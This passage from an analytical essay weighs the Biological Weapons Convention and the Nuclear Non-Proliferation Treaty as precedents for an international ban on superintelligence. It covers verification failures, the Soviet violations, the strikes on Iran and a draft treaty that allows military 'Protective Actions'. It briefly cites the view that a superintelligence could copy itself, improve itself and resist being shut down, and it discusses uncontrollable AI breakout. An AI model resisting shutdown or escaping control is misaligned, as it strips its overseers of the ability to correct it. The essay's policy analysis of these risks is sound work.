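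One of several explanations for Nixon's decision is that biological weapons had little military value. They act slowly, and their effects depend on the weather, so a commander could not count on them. Nixon's decision on lethal chemical weapons the same day supports this view. The army valued them more than biological weapons, and he kept the stockpile while promising not to use them first.

The United States also had nuclear weapons, so it had little need for biological ones as a deterrent. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled asking him whether to keep a few germ weapons to deter attacks. Nixon answered that if anyone used germs against the United States, it would respond with nuclear weapons.

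Public pressure probably affected the timing of Nixon's decision. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army site in Utah after a nerve gas test, and critics at home and abroad were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. These were all chemicals, but the protests also drew scrutiny to biological weapons, which Nixon could give up more easily than chemical ones.

Scientists also gave Nixon a strategic reason. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, argued that biological weapons could give poorer countries a cheap means of mass destruction. In his view, the United States already had nuclear weapons, which were far more expensive, so it would be safer if nobody had biological weapons, and it should not pioneer a technology that others could copy.

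These explanations are compatible, and most of them make the case less encouraging for campaigners against superintelligence. Nixon gave up a weapon that his generals did not much want and had a better substitute for. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, thinks the biological and chemical bans were easier to agree than a ban on autonomous weapons would be, because some powerful countries regarded the banned weapons as less effective than others they had, and so also cared less about monitoring. A government that expects superintelligence to bring decisive power has no substitute for it.

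The best argument for campaigners to adapt is Meselson's, that a leading power may gain from a ban if the technology would otherwise spread to rivals and weaken its position. But it persuades only a government that fears the technology's spread more than it values its lead, and the White House currently talks about AI as a race to win.

Nixon's decision helped the diplomats in Geneva, who had been arguing over whether to deal with biological and chemical weapons together. In 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand for a joint treaty. The BWC opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union became its depositaries, the governments that keep the official text and receive ratifications. Israel never signed, but membership has grown to 189 states, according to *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026).

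### A ban defined by purpose

In Article I of the convention, each state promises never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain certain biological agents and toxins. The article covers any agent or toxin, without listing them, of a type or in a quantity that has "no justification for prophylactic [disease-preventing], protective or other peaceful purposes". It also prohibits weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents or toxins for hostile purposes. Article II requires states to destroy whatever they already hold or convert it to peaceful use.

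Specialists call this way of defining a ban the general purpose criterion. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), one of Richard Guthrie's daily reports from the negotiations, describes it as reversing the usual presumption. Everything relevant to the convention is prohibited unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose.

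This wording has lasted well. The BWC applies to pathogens that nobody had discovered in 1972. In August 2026 the chairman of the current talks pointed to reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses never seen in nature, and Article I covers such viruses without amendment. Britain's 1990 embryo law, by contrast, defined embryos by how they were made, so it did not cover cloning.

The drawback is that an inspector would have to judge intentions. A vaccine manufacturer may grow a dangerous microbe in bulk for good reasons, and a defence laboratory needs samples of the diseases it protects soldiers against. A hostile programme could use the same buildings, equipment and staff. Inspectors could look for quantities that match no known product, or for records that do not fit the work, but a competent cheat would prepare an innocent explanation. Measuring stocks would not help much either,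 because a state could regrow them from a small sample.

Even honest governments can disagree about what counts as defence. In September 2001 The New York Times reported that American agencies had secretly run several projects to understand the threat from biological weapons. Officials said the work was defensive and therefore legal, while some arms control specialists, looking at the same facts, thought parts of it broke the treaty.

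A ban on superintelligence could copy the breadth of Article I, because it too would have to cover techniques that nobody has invented yet. But an exemption for peaceful purposes, like the one in Article I, would allow almost every project that the ban is meant to stop. Advocates mainly fear that nobody could control a superintelligence, in which case one built by a company to cure cancer would be as dangerous as one built by an army to win a war.

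The difference also weakens the comparison as a moral argument. The convention's preamble calls the use of biological weapons "repugnant to the conscience of mankind", and people feel that revulsion toward those who deliberately spread disease. AI companies say they want to cure diseases and make people richer. Campaigners have to persuade the public that building superintelligence is wrong whatever the builder intends, and the BWC is little help with that because it allows medical research on the same microbes.

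### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s and expanded that work after signing the treaty. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that operated under the cover of a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Wasil and colleagues date the programme from 1973 to 1991 and say it had more than 50,000 staff, a figure that probably includes military laboratories outside Biopreparat. The programme produced large quantities of pathogens, including those that cause anthrax and smallpox, and prepared some for delivery by intercontinental missile.

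Western governments had a strong hint in April 1979, when anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected an accident at a military laboratory and asked for an explanation, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Meselson, whose advice had helped bring about the American renunciation, found the Soviet account plausible through much of the 1980s. After the Soviet collapse, he led the team that visited the city and showed that the victims had been downwind of the military site. Because outsiders had no right to inspect, they had argued for over a decade about a question that a few weeks of fieldwork largely settled.

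The scale of the programme became clear only when insiders disclosed it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official, reached the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had continued an offensive programme after joining the convention. He banned such work by decree in April, and in May he said the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

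Britain, Russia and the United States then agreed to visit one another's sites, starting with civilian ones. The visits ended in the mid-1990s because the three governments could not agree on access to military laboratories. Russian officials have since denied that there was ever an offensive programme, and the US State Department has asserted in its annual compliance reports since 2021 that Russia still has one. Russia rejects the charge, and the BWC has no body that could investigate it independently.

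The Soviet Union was a depositary of the treaty it broke, so its violation is hard to dismiss as the behaviour of an outlaw state. The violation also complicates the evidence from Nixon's decision, because the United States gave up weapons it valued little, while the Soviet Union valued them more and kept them. Neither case shows the treaty stopping a great power from keeping a banned weapon it strongly wanted.

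Mistrust seems to have been part of the reason the Soviet Union violated the convention. Alibek wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991 and found nothing. This is some evidence for inspections, because an earlier tour might have removed one of the Soviet excuses. But the 1991 tour took place as the Soviet Union was falling apart, and the official report of the visit still claimed there were signs of an American programme.

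South Africa had a secret biological weapons programme in the 1980s although it belonged to the BWC. Iraq had signed the BWC but not ratified it when it built its own programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors with sweeping powers noticed that Iraq had imported far more laboratory supplies than its hospitals could use, and in 1995 the government admitted to an offensive programme. These inspections are a better precedent for biological verification than anything in the BWC, but the UN Security Council imposed them on a defeated country, and no great power has accepted anything similar.

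### Why the convention still has no inspectors

A state that suspects another of breaking the BWC can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members, including Russia, could veto action. Since 1987 the parties have exchanged annual reports on their high-security laboratories, defence programmes, vaccine factories and unusual disease outbreaks. Nobody checks these reports, and many governments do not send them. The convention's support office has three full-time staff, according to Wasil and colleagues.

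After the Cold War, governments tried to add a verification system. In 1991 they asked a group of experts, known as VEREX, to study which measures were technically possible. A separate group began negotiating a legally binding protocol a few years later. By 2001 its chairman had a full draft, under which states would declare their most relevant facilities, allow visits to them, and accept investigations when another party raised a serious suspicion.

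The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001, and the negotiations collapsed. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, objected that the protocol would still allow a violator to "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". American officials also worried that visiting inspectors would learn the trade secrets of drug and biotechnology companies.

It is hard to satisfy both objections at once, because inspectors with more access catch more cheats but also see more secrets. The draft's supporters thought that even imperfect checks would make cheating harder and more expensive, while the US government thought they would burden honest laboratories and create false confidence. Any inspectorate for AI would face the same trade-off, since companies and armies guard their algorithms at least as closely as drug companies guard their formulas.

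Governments did not seriously take up verification again until the treaty's 2022 review conference. That conference created a working group on seven subjects, including compliance and verification, scientific advice, and help for poorer countries with peaceful biology. Delegates hoped the group would finish by the end of 2025, fifty years after the convention entered into force, but it missed that date. Russia then blocked the agenda at the annual meeting in December 2025, and the meeting ended after one day. Delegates used the remaining days to keep negotiating the group's draft.

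The group works by consensus, so a single delegation can hold up the text. Most delegations broadly support the draft, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), but Iran and Russia have objected in recent sessions. The United States has questioned references to "legally-binding" measures and wants verification to cover only the core prohibitions and the destruction of stocks. Many other states want it to cover more of the treaty, and some would include the promise to share peaceful technology. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that delegates also remain divided over export controls. Some countries want easier access to biological materials and equipment, while others insist on their right to refuse a sale that might help a weapons programme.

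By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft, formally or informally, but every agreed paragraph lapses if the whole document fails. The last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding", according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Some delegates have begun to talk quietly about moving the work to a different forum, and Guthrie thinks the 1925 protocol would be an obvious choice.

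Success in December would still leave the BWC without an inspectorate. The draft would have the 2027 review conference set up another working group to consider what verification measures might be possible. More than fifty years after the treaty came into force, its members are still negotiating the process for verification talks.

### The American proposal to verify with AI

In September 2025 the United States appeared to change its position. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025) argued in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that the details mattered less than the unexpected political opening, and urged the convention's members to use it.

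The Trench, a blog by a disarmament specialist with 29 years' experience of BWC meetings, was much more sceptical. The passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and the White House published no accompanying plan. On 15 December Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, spoke about the idea at a lunchtime event in Geneva. He suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He turned to verification only at the end, calling for "new thinking" without mentioning AI. The speakers avoided a question about how anyone would establish that an AI verification system worked.

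Some of these uses are sensible. Software can compare shipping records, scientific papers and government declarations faster than a small staff can, and a mismatch between such records helped to expose Iraq's biological weapons program. But AI could not give inspectors the right to enter a building, which members have failed to agree on since the 1990s. Governments would also have to trust whoever built the system and chose its data, and a state that rejects accusations from American intelligence is unlikely to accept one based on the output of an American model.

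### Whether a leaky ban is worth having

Critics of the BWC regard the Soviet programme as decisive evidence against it. The Soviet Union, a founding member, employed tens of thousands of people in breach of the treaty for almost two decades, and defectors revealed the extent of the programme. Wasil and colleagues blame the treaty's lack of verification and its reliance on states to report on themselves. They conclude that an AI agreement would probably need effective verification as its foundation, because AI could be very valuable to a state that cheated.

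Defenders answer that a treaty can make a difference even if some states break it. Trager observes that only Syria has recently claimed to have biological weapons, and that scientists could not admit to working on them. A government that hides its weapons cannot openly threaten anyone with them, recruit for the programme at universities, or sell the weapons at an arms fair. It also risks an employee defecting. CBW Events calls the convention an "underlying success" because biological weapons have not spread in the way many commentators feared, and gives the treaty much of the credit.

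Trager concedes that we cannot know which weapons states would have built without the Biological Weapons Convention. Most governments might have ignored biological weapons anyway, for the same military reasons that made it easy for Nixon to renounce them. But the Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa all thought them worth developing, so there was some demand. More governments would probably have acquired them if anyone could buy and display them, as states do with missiles. The ban's defenders therefore seem to be right that it is worth having.

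A ban on biological weapons can reduce the danger even if some states violate it, because the danger grows with the number of states that hold them. If three states keep secret arsenals where twenty would otherwise have had open ones, there are fewer stocks to use, lose or sell. The violators may also never attack anyone. The Soviet weapons program was the treaty's worst failure, but the Soviet Union did not use those weapons in a war.

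If the campaigners are right about the danger, a ban on superintelligence would not have that second line of defence, because building the machine could cause disaster even if its owner did not mean to use it against anyone. Reducing the number of builders would still help, but by less. Suppose that each secret project had a one in five chance of success over a decade, independently of the others. A leaky ban that cut the number of projects from twenty to three would lower the chance that at least one succeeded from about 99 per cent to about 49 per cent. That is a large reduction, but the remaining risk would still be high.

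The real figures could be better or worse. A ban might drive away investors and talented engineers, making each remaining project much less likely to succeed. But the governments most willing to cheat might also have the most money and computers. The Soviet Union, which violated the BWC, was among the states best equipped to do so. A ban that only delays superintelligence could still be valuable if researchers used the time to learn how to control it.

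In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue instead that a government that understood the danger would have no reason to cheat. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* compares the race for superintelligence to suicide and points out that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons. If every leader came to see the race as suicidal, the Soviet precedent would matter much less, because Soviet leaders thought their programme would make them stronger.

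But belief in the danger would have to be both very strong and very widespread. Soviet scientists worked on smallpox even though it could have spread back to their own population. Leaders can tell themselves that they will manage a risk their rivals would mishandle. The supplement concedes that some governments might not understand the threat and says that the others may have to use force against them. The others would first have to know that someone was cheating, and the BWC gave its members no reliable way to find out.

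If a single violation is enough to cause a catastrophe, the defenders' reading of the BWC can justify a superintelligence ban only as a way to lower the odds or gain time. The critics' reading is less encouraging but more useful to people drafting such a ban. It suggests that they should agree on inspection rights before the treaty comes into force, since the BWC's members left this for later and still have not agreed.

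## Nuclear non-proliferation and the use of force

Governments have gone further to enforce limits on nuclear weapons than on any other technology in this debate. They have sent inspectors, imposed sanctions and bombed suspected weapons plants. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that this method "has worked before". More than eighty years after the first atomic bomb, there has been no large-scale nuclear war, although many experts expected one after 1945. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcing a ban. They think a ban that delayed superintelligence by eighty years might well be enough.

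Yudkowsky had already called for military enforcement in his March 2023 *Time* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He asked governments to shut down the large computer clusters that train AI and to limit the computing power that anyone, including armies, could use. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk of large training runs.

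Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky wanted people to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his remedy would probably cause. The headline is a little unfair, because he was comparing nuclear war with human extinction, which he expects advanced AI to cause. But readers who think extinction is unlikely have good reason to consider his remedy more dangerous than the problem.

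Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, compares superintelligence with nuclear weapons in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI. He calls a nuclear weapon "an instrument rather than an agent" because it cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down, whereas a superintelligence could do all three. Even with weapons that their owners control, he writes, the world has avoided disaster through statecraft and luck, and sometimes only very narrowly.

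Browne's distinction is a good reason to fear superintelligence, but it also makes eighty years of nuclear peace weaker evidence for a ban. During those years, several governments had nuclear weapons and chose not to use them, partly because they feared retaliation. A ban on superintelligence would require governments not to build it at all. The closer precedent is therefore the much smaller achievement of keeping most countries from building a bomb.

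### The bargain of 1968

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It divides its members into two classes. Countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states. They are the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China, and they promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them. All other members promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons.

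In return for that promise, the treaty recognises every member's right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The members without weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they do not divert nuclear material to bombs. Under Article VI, all members promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *The NPT after New York* notes that the article sets no timetable, and the five may keep their weapons in the meantime. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

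The bargain also makes it safer for a country to forgo the bomb, because its neighbours do the same, and this benefit does not depend on the five nuclear-weapon states. *A Broken Bargain?*, from BASIC, a British think tank on nuclear policy, describes this as a form of collective security. Brazil and Argentina, for instance, ran rival nuclear programmes in the 1970s and 1980s, then agreed to inspect each other and eventually joined the treaty.

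### How inspectors count uranium and plutonium

Under IAEA safeguards, a government declares its nuclear material and the plants that hold it. For each plant, inspectors take the amount present at the last count, add what has arrived and subtract what has left. They then weigh and sample the material to check whether the real amount matches the records. Between visits, cameras and seals help show whether anyone has moved it.

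To decide which discrepancies matter, the agency uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium is highly enriched if at least 20 per cent of it is uranium-235. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent, most reactor fuel 3 to 5 per cent, and a typical weapon about 90 per cent. For uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, the threshold is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, because a bomb-maker would still have to enrich it much further.

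The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, because a prepared state could quickly turn it into a weapon.

Before the strikes of June 2025, the IAEA calculated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, the stockpile would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. This is consistent with the agency's warning, reported by Shafaq News in June 2026, that the material would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

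The method has two well-known weaknesses. In a large plant, a small measurement error can hide a bomb's worth of material. If a factory handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Audits also reveal little about material that a government never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq, an NPT member, had run a large secret weapons programme, partly at sites next to ones the IAEA regularly visited. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in the countries that accept it.

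The nuclear non-proliferation system is imperfect, but it has an advantage that a ban on superintelligence would lack. A bomb needs a known minimum of rare material, and scientific progress has not made that material easy to obtain. AI has no equivalent fixed minimum, because the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling.

### Nine nuclear states

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed countries. Today there are nine. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), they had 12,241 warheads between them in January 2025, of which the United States and Russia owned 90 per cent.

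The histories of individual countries are better evidence of what the treaty achieved than the gap between 25 and nine, because several countries wanted a bomb and had made progress towards one before they stopped. The gap does not measure the treaty's effect, because Kennedy was warning of a possibility while seeking support for a nuclear test ban, and some countries on any such list would have lost interest on their own.

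South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear arsenal and given all of it up. It secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them around 1990, joined the NPT in 1991 and disclosed them in 1993. Its white minority government had strong reasons to disarm: the Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, and the government expected to hand over power. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine returned the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia by 1996, although Moscow had kept control of the launch codes. Sweden abandoned a weapons programme in the 1960s, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end theirs in the 1970s.

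The countries that chose not to build nuclear weapons are much better evidence of restraint than the absence of cloned children. They had the money and skill to pursue a decisive weapon, and some, such as Japan and Germany, could probably still build one fairly quickly. But many of them had American protection or depended on the United States too much to defy it. The NPT made their decision a legal commitment and let them check one another's compliance, while the alliances gave them some of the security that a bomb would have provided.

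Four states have nuclear weapons besides the five recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Three of them, Israel, India and Pakistan, never joined the treaty, so they did not violate it by building weapons. Israel has never acknowledged its arsenal, which it probably had by the late 1960s. India tested a device in 1974, and India and Pakistan both tested weapons in 1998.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. When inspectors began work in 1992, their measurements did not match its account of how much plutonium it had made. The IAEA demanded a special inspection after member governments supplied intelligence about undeclared production. North Korea refused and, in March 1993, announced that it would leave the treaty. The United States considered bombing its reactor site at Yongbyon in 1994 but negotiated instead, partly because a war could have killed huge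 numbers of people in and around Seoul. Under the deal, North Korea froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two safer reactors.

The deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of running a secret uranium programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal again in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The UN Security Council responded with increasingly severe sanctions, but the arsenal kept growing. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that had monitored those sanctions.

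North Korea is the clearest case of breakout, in which a party leaves or breaks an agreement and rushes to acquire the prohibited capability. The safeguards worked, since inspectors noticed a discrepancy in its plutonium more than a decade before its first nuclear test. But other governments never found a way to make North Korea comply that had consequences they were willing to accept.

### The treaty under strain in 2026

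The five recognised nuclear powers have been moving away from their commitment to pursue disarmament. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, although Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier. According to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026), Russia offered to observe the limits for another year, but the United States did not accept. The same article cites an estimate that the number of deployed warheads worldwide rose during 2025.

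The NPT's members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and on 22 May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) traces the final breakdown to one sentence stating that Iran could never "seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on keeping it, but Iran rejected it and wanted the document to condemn the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

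Another obstacle besides Iran, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), was the five nuclear powers' refusal to talk seriously about disarmament. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five cooperated only to remove commitments from the draft that would have required them to do more about their own arsenals. Negotiators also dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons, apparently because Russia objected.

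The Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force. It has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), and only North Korea has ever announced its withdrawal. But Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the treaty's five nuclear powers not to assume that other countries would keep their promises while the five neglected their own.

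### Sanctions, sabotage and the strikes on Iran

The IAEA cannot punish violators itself, but its board of 35 countries can report them to the Security Council, which may impose sanctions or authorise force. The Council's five veto-holding members are also the NPT's recognised nuclear powers.

Governments have tried nearly every means of enforcement on Iran. An exiled opposition group exposed secret nuclear sites in 2002, inspectors confirmed violations, and the Security Council imposed sanctions from 2006. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, reportedly created by the United States and Israel, destroyed perhaps a thousand of Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium.

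In 2015 Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and to accept much closer inspection, in exchange for relief from sanctions. According to Wasil and colleagues, IAEA reports confirmed that Iran initially kept to the deal even after the United States withdrew in 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits as American sanctions tightened. Sanctions and negotiation therefore produced a period of restraint that inspectors could verify, which ended after one of the governments enforcing the deal abandoned it.

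On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel, which has never joined the NPT, began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The Security Council had not authorised the attacks.

Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, except for one at Isfahan that Iran had declared but never let the IAEA inspect. As of early December 2026, Iran is not known to have built a bomb. Supporters of the strikes can reasonably say that rebuilding will take time and that the delay is valuable.

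But inspectors could no longer monitor the material. The IAEA withdrew its staff at the end of June 2025 for their safety, and Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation a few days later. Iran and the IAEA agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran declared that agreement void in November. These dates come from the text of an IAEA report that the Iranian news site Tabnak published in November 2026.

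Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reported that inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but had no access to other facilities. The agency says it cannot confirm that Iran hasn't diverted declared material, though this doesn't mean that it has. The agency's director, Rafael Grossi, said in June that there was a "widespread impression" that the enriched uranium was still near Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The agency aims to notice a missing bomb's worth of uranium within a month, but it has been unable to check ten times that amount for well over a year.

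The strikes did not settle the dispute either. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, and Shafaq News reported that three months of fighting had barely changed the IAEA's overall assessment of Iran's nuclear programme. In September the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still accusing Iran of "stonewalling" inspectors.

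Iran may also leave the NPT. Iran's state broadcaster PressTV reported in *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) that lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill in September. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026) that Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, suggested on 1 November that the country could withdraw if hostilities resumed.

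Earlier attacks had mixed results. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Saddam Hussein responded by expanding a secret weapons programme that ended only after the 1991 war. Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria is not known to have tried again. In December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed Iraq (Operation Desert Fox) for obstructing inspectors. The inspectors left just before the attack and stayed away for almost four years. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq to remove weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist.

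The strikes on Iran are good evidence that governments will use force against a weaker state they suspect of seeking nuclear weapons, and that bombs can set back a programme that depends on large, expensive machines. They give little reason to think that force makes a government comply. Force might also fail to secure compliance with a ban on superintelligence, because bombing a data centre would destroy its chips but not any copies of a model stored elsewhere, or what the engineers had learned.

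### Force in the draft treaty

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, by Yudkowsky and Soares and published by If Anyone Builds It, would write this kind of enforcement into law. Article XII allows a member state to take "Protective Actions" when it has credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence, or is about to, in violation of the treaty's limits. The target can be any state or organisation, including a country that never signed. The permitted actions include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware.

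The article also contains safeguards against abuse. A state may use force only as a last resort and must keep it proportionate. Except in emergencies, it must first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publicly explain what it is attacking and under what conditions it would stop, and it may not use the attack to seize territory or overthrow a government. The treaty's Executive Council reviews each action afterwards. Other members promise not to retaliate against a proper Protective Action or treat it as aggression.

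The NPT contains nothing like this. Its members may ask the Security Council to act, and Israel and the United States acted outside the treaty when they bombed Iran. According to the commentary on the draft, existing agreements often leave the threat of force implicit, and stating it openly would make both the threat and its limits clearer. This is a fair point, since a government that knows exactly what will provoke an attack is less likely to provoke one by mistake.

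Applying the rule to states that have not signed the treaty is harder to justify. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one reader objected that Yudkowsky was proposing attacks on countries whether or not they had signed up. Under international law, a treaty generally cannot bind a state that has not accepted it. The draft relies instead on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but a training run that might eventually produce a dangerous machine is a much less immediate threat.

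The draft also makes it easier to find a country guilty, because it presumes that any unauthorised AI development beyond its computing limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. A non-member could therefore become a target for training a model that it sincerely considers an ordinary commercial product. The drafters included this presumption because they do not know how close a developer could safely come to superintelligence. But evidence can be credible and still wrong, as the American case against Iraq was in 2003, and the draft would permit an attack based on it.

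The past targets of such attacks have also been much weaker than their attackers. Article XII would have to work against the countries that lead in AI, above all the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964, before its first test, and decided against it. Nobody has since tried to disarm a nuclear power by force. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a coalition of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain that could deter any reckless outsider. That coalition would be formidable, but the scenario assumes that the countries most likely to violate a ban have already agreed to enforce it.

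### How a superintelligence ban would differ from the NPT

The NPT let its leading powers keep their nuclear weapons, which gave them a selfish reason to support it. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals in 1968, but neither wanted West Germany or other countries to acquire the bomb. A ban on superintelligence would require the leaders to give up the technology too. In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares stress that they do not want states to build superintelligence in place of companies.

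Equal treatment would avoid the resentment that has damaged the NPT, and no government would have to dismantle an arsenal, since none has a superintelligence yet. The draft treaty also copies the NPT in rewarding members. Only members could own large numbers of AI chips or run supervised AI projects, much as NPT members may use nuclear energy under safeguards.

The closest nuclear precedent for equal treatment is discouraging, however. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear activity, and offered to give up its own bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not surrender its veto over punishments. The proposal, known as the Baruch Plan after the American negotiator Bernard Baruch, was never adopted. More than twenty years later, the two powers agreed on a non-proliferation treaty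 that let them keep the large arsenals they had by then.

The Baruch Plan failed even though the bombing of Hiroshima had shown everyone what the weapon could do less than two years earlier. Superintelligence has had no comparable demonstration. Browne answers that expert warnings should be enough. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some scientists worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, so they did the calculations, found the danger extremely unlikely and went ahead. He writes that leading AI scientists now say they have no means of controlling machines more intelligent than people. Unlike the physicists, who could check their calculation, AI researchers have no agreed way to calculate the likelihood of a catastrophe, and they still disagree widely about it.

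The bombing of Hiroshima frightened governments and encouraged restraint, but it also proved that the bomb worked. By 1964, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested one. A dramatic demonstration of powerful AI could likewise attract imitators. In *Time*, Yudkowsky argued that humanity could not learn from a failure with superintelligence because everyone would be dead. If he is right, governments would have to act on weaker evidence than they had in 1946, when they could not agree on international control of nuclear weapons.

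The draft treaty cites one precedent for acting early, a 1995 protocol prohibiting laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. States agreed to it before armies had used these weapons widely. However, according to the commentary, the protocol is not meant to stop anyone from testing such a laser or making one by accident. Armies also lost little by accepting it, because they could keep lasers for aiming and measuring distance.

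The most serious difference is how many failures each agreement can withstand. Nuclear weapons spread to four countries beyond the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, and the world has so far survived. The commentary on the draft treaty says that a superintelligence breakout "cannot be allowed to happen even once" and compares a single breakout to a mass nuclear exchange.

By that standard, success should be measured by how long an agreement kept anyone new from building the weapon, not by the eighty years without nuclear war. India, which had never joined the NPT, tested a nuclear device four years after the treaty came into force. The first test by a country that had joined was North Korea's, after 36 years. A superintelligence ban that held its members for 36 years would provide less than half the time that Yudkowsky and Soares hope for, and only if no country outside it succeeded sooner.

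## The treaty drafts and the problem of verification

A ban on superintelligence would not last long unless its members could tell whether the others were obeying it. Critics doubt this is possible, because the same chips run permitted and forbidden programs, and an algorithm is only information. Three draft treaties written since 2023 try to answer this objection with methods from arms control. The methods work best on large collections of AI chips and worst on research, and research matters more the longer a ban lasts.

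### Three drafts

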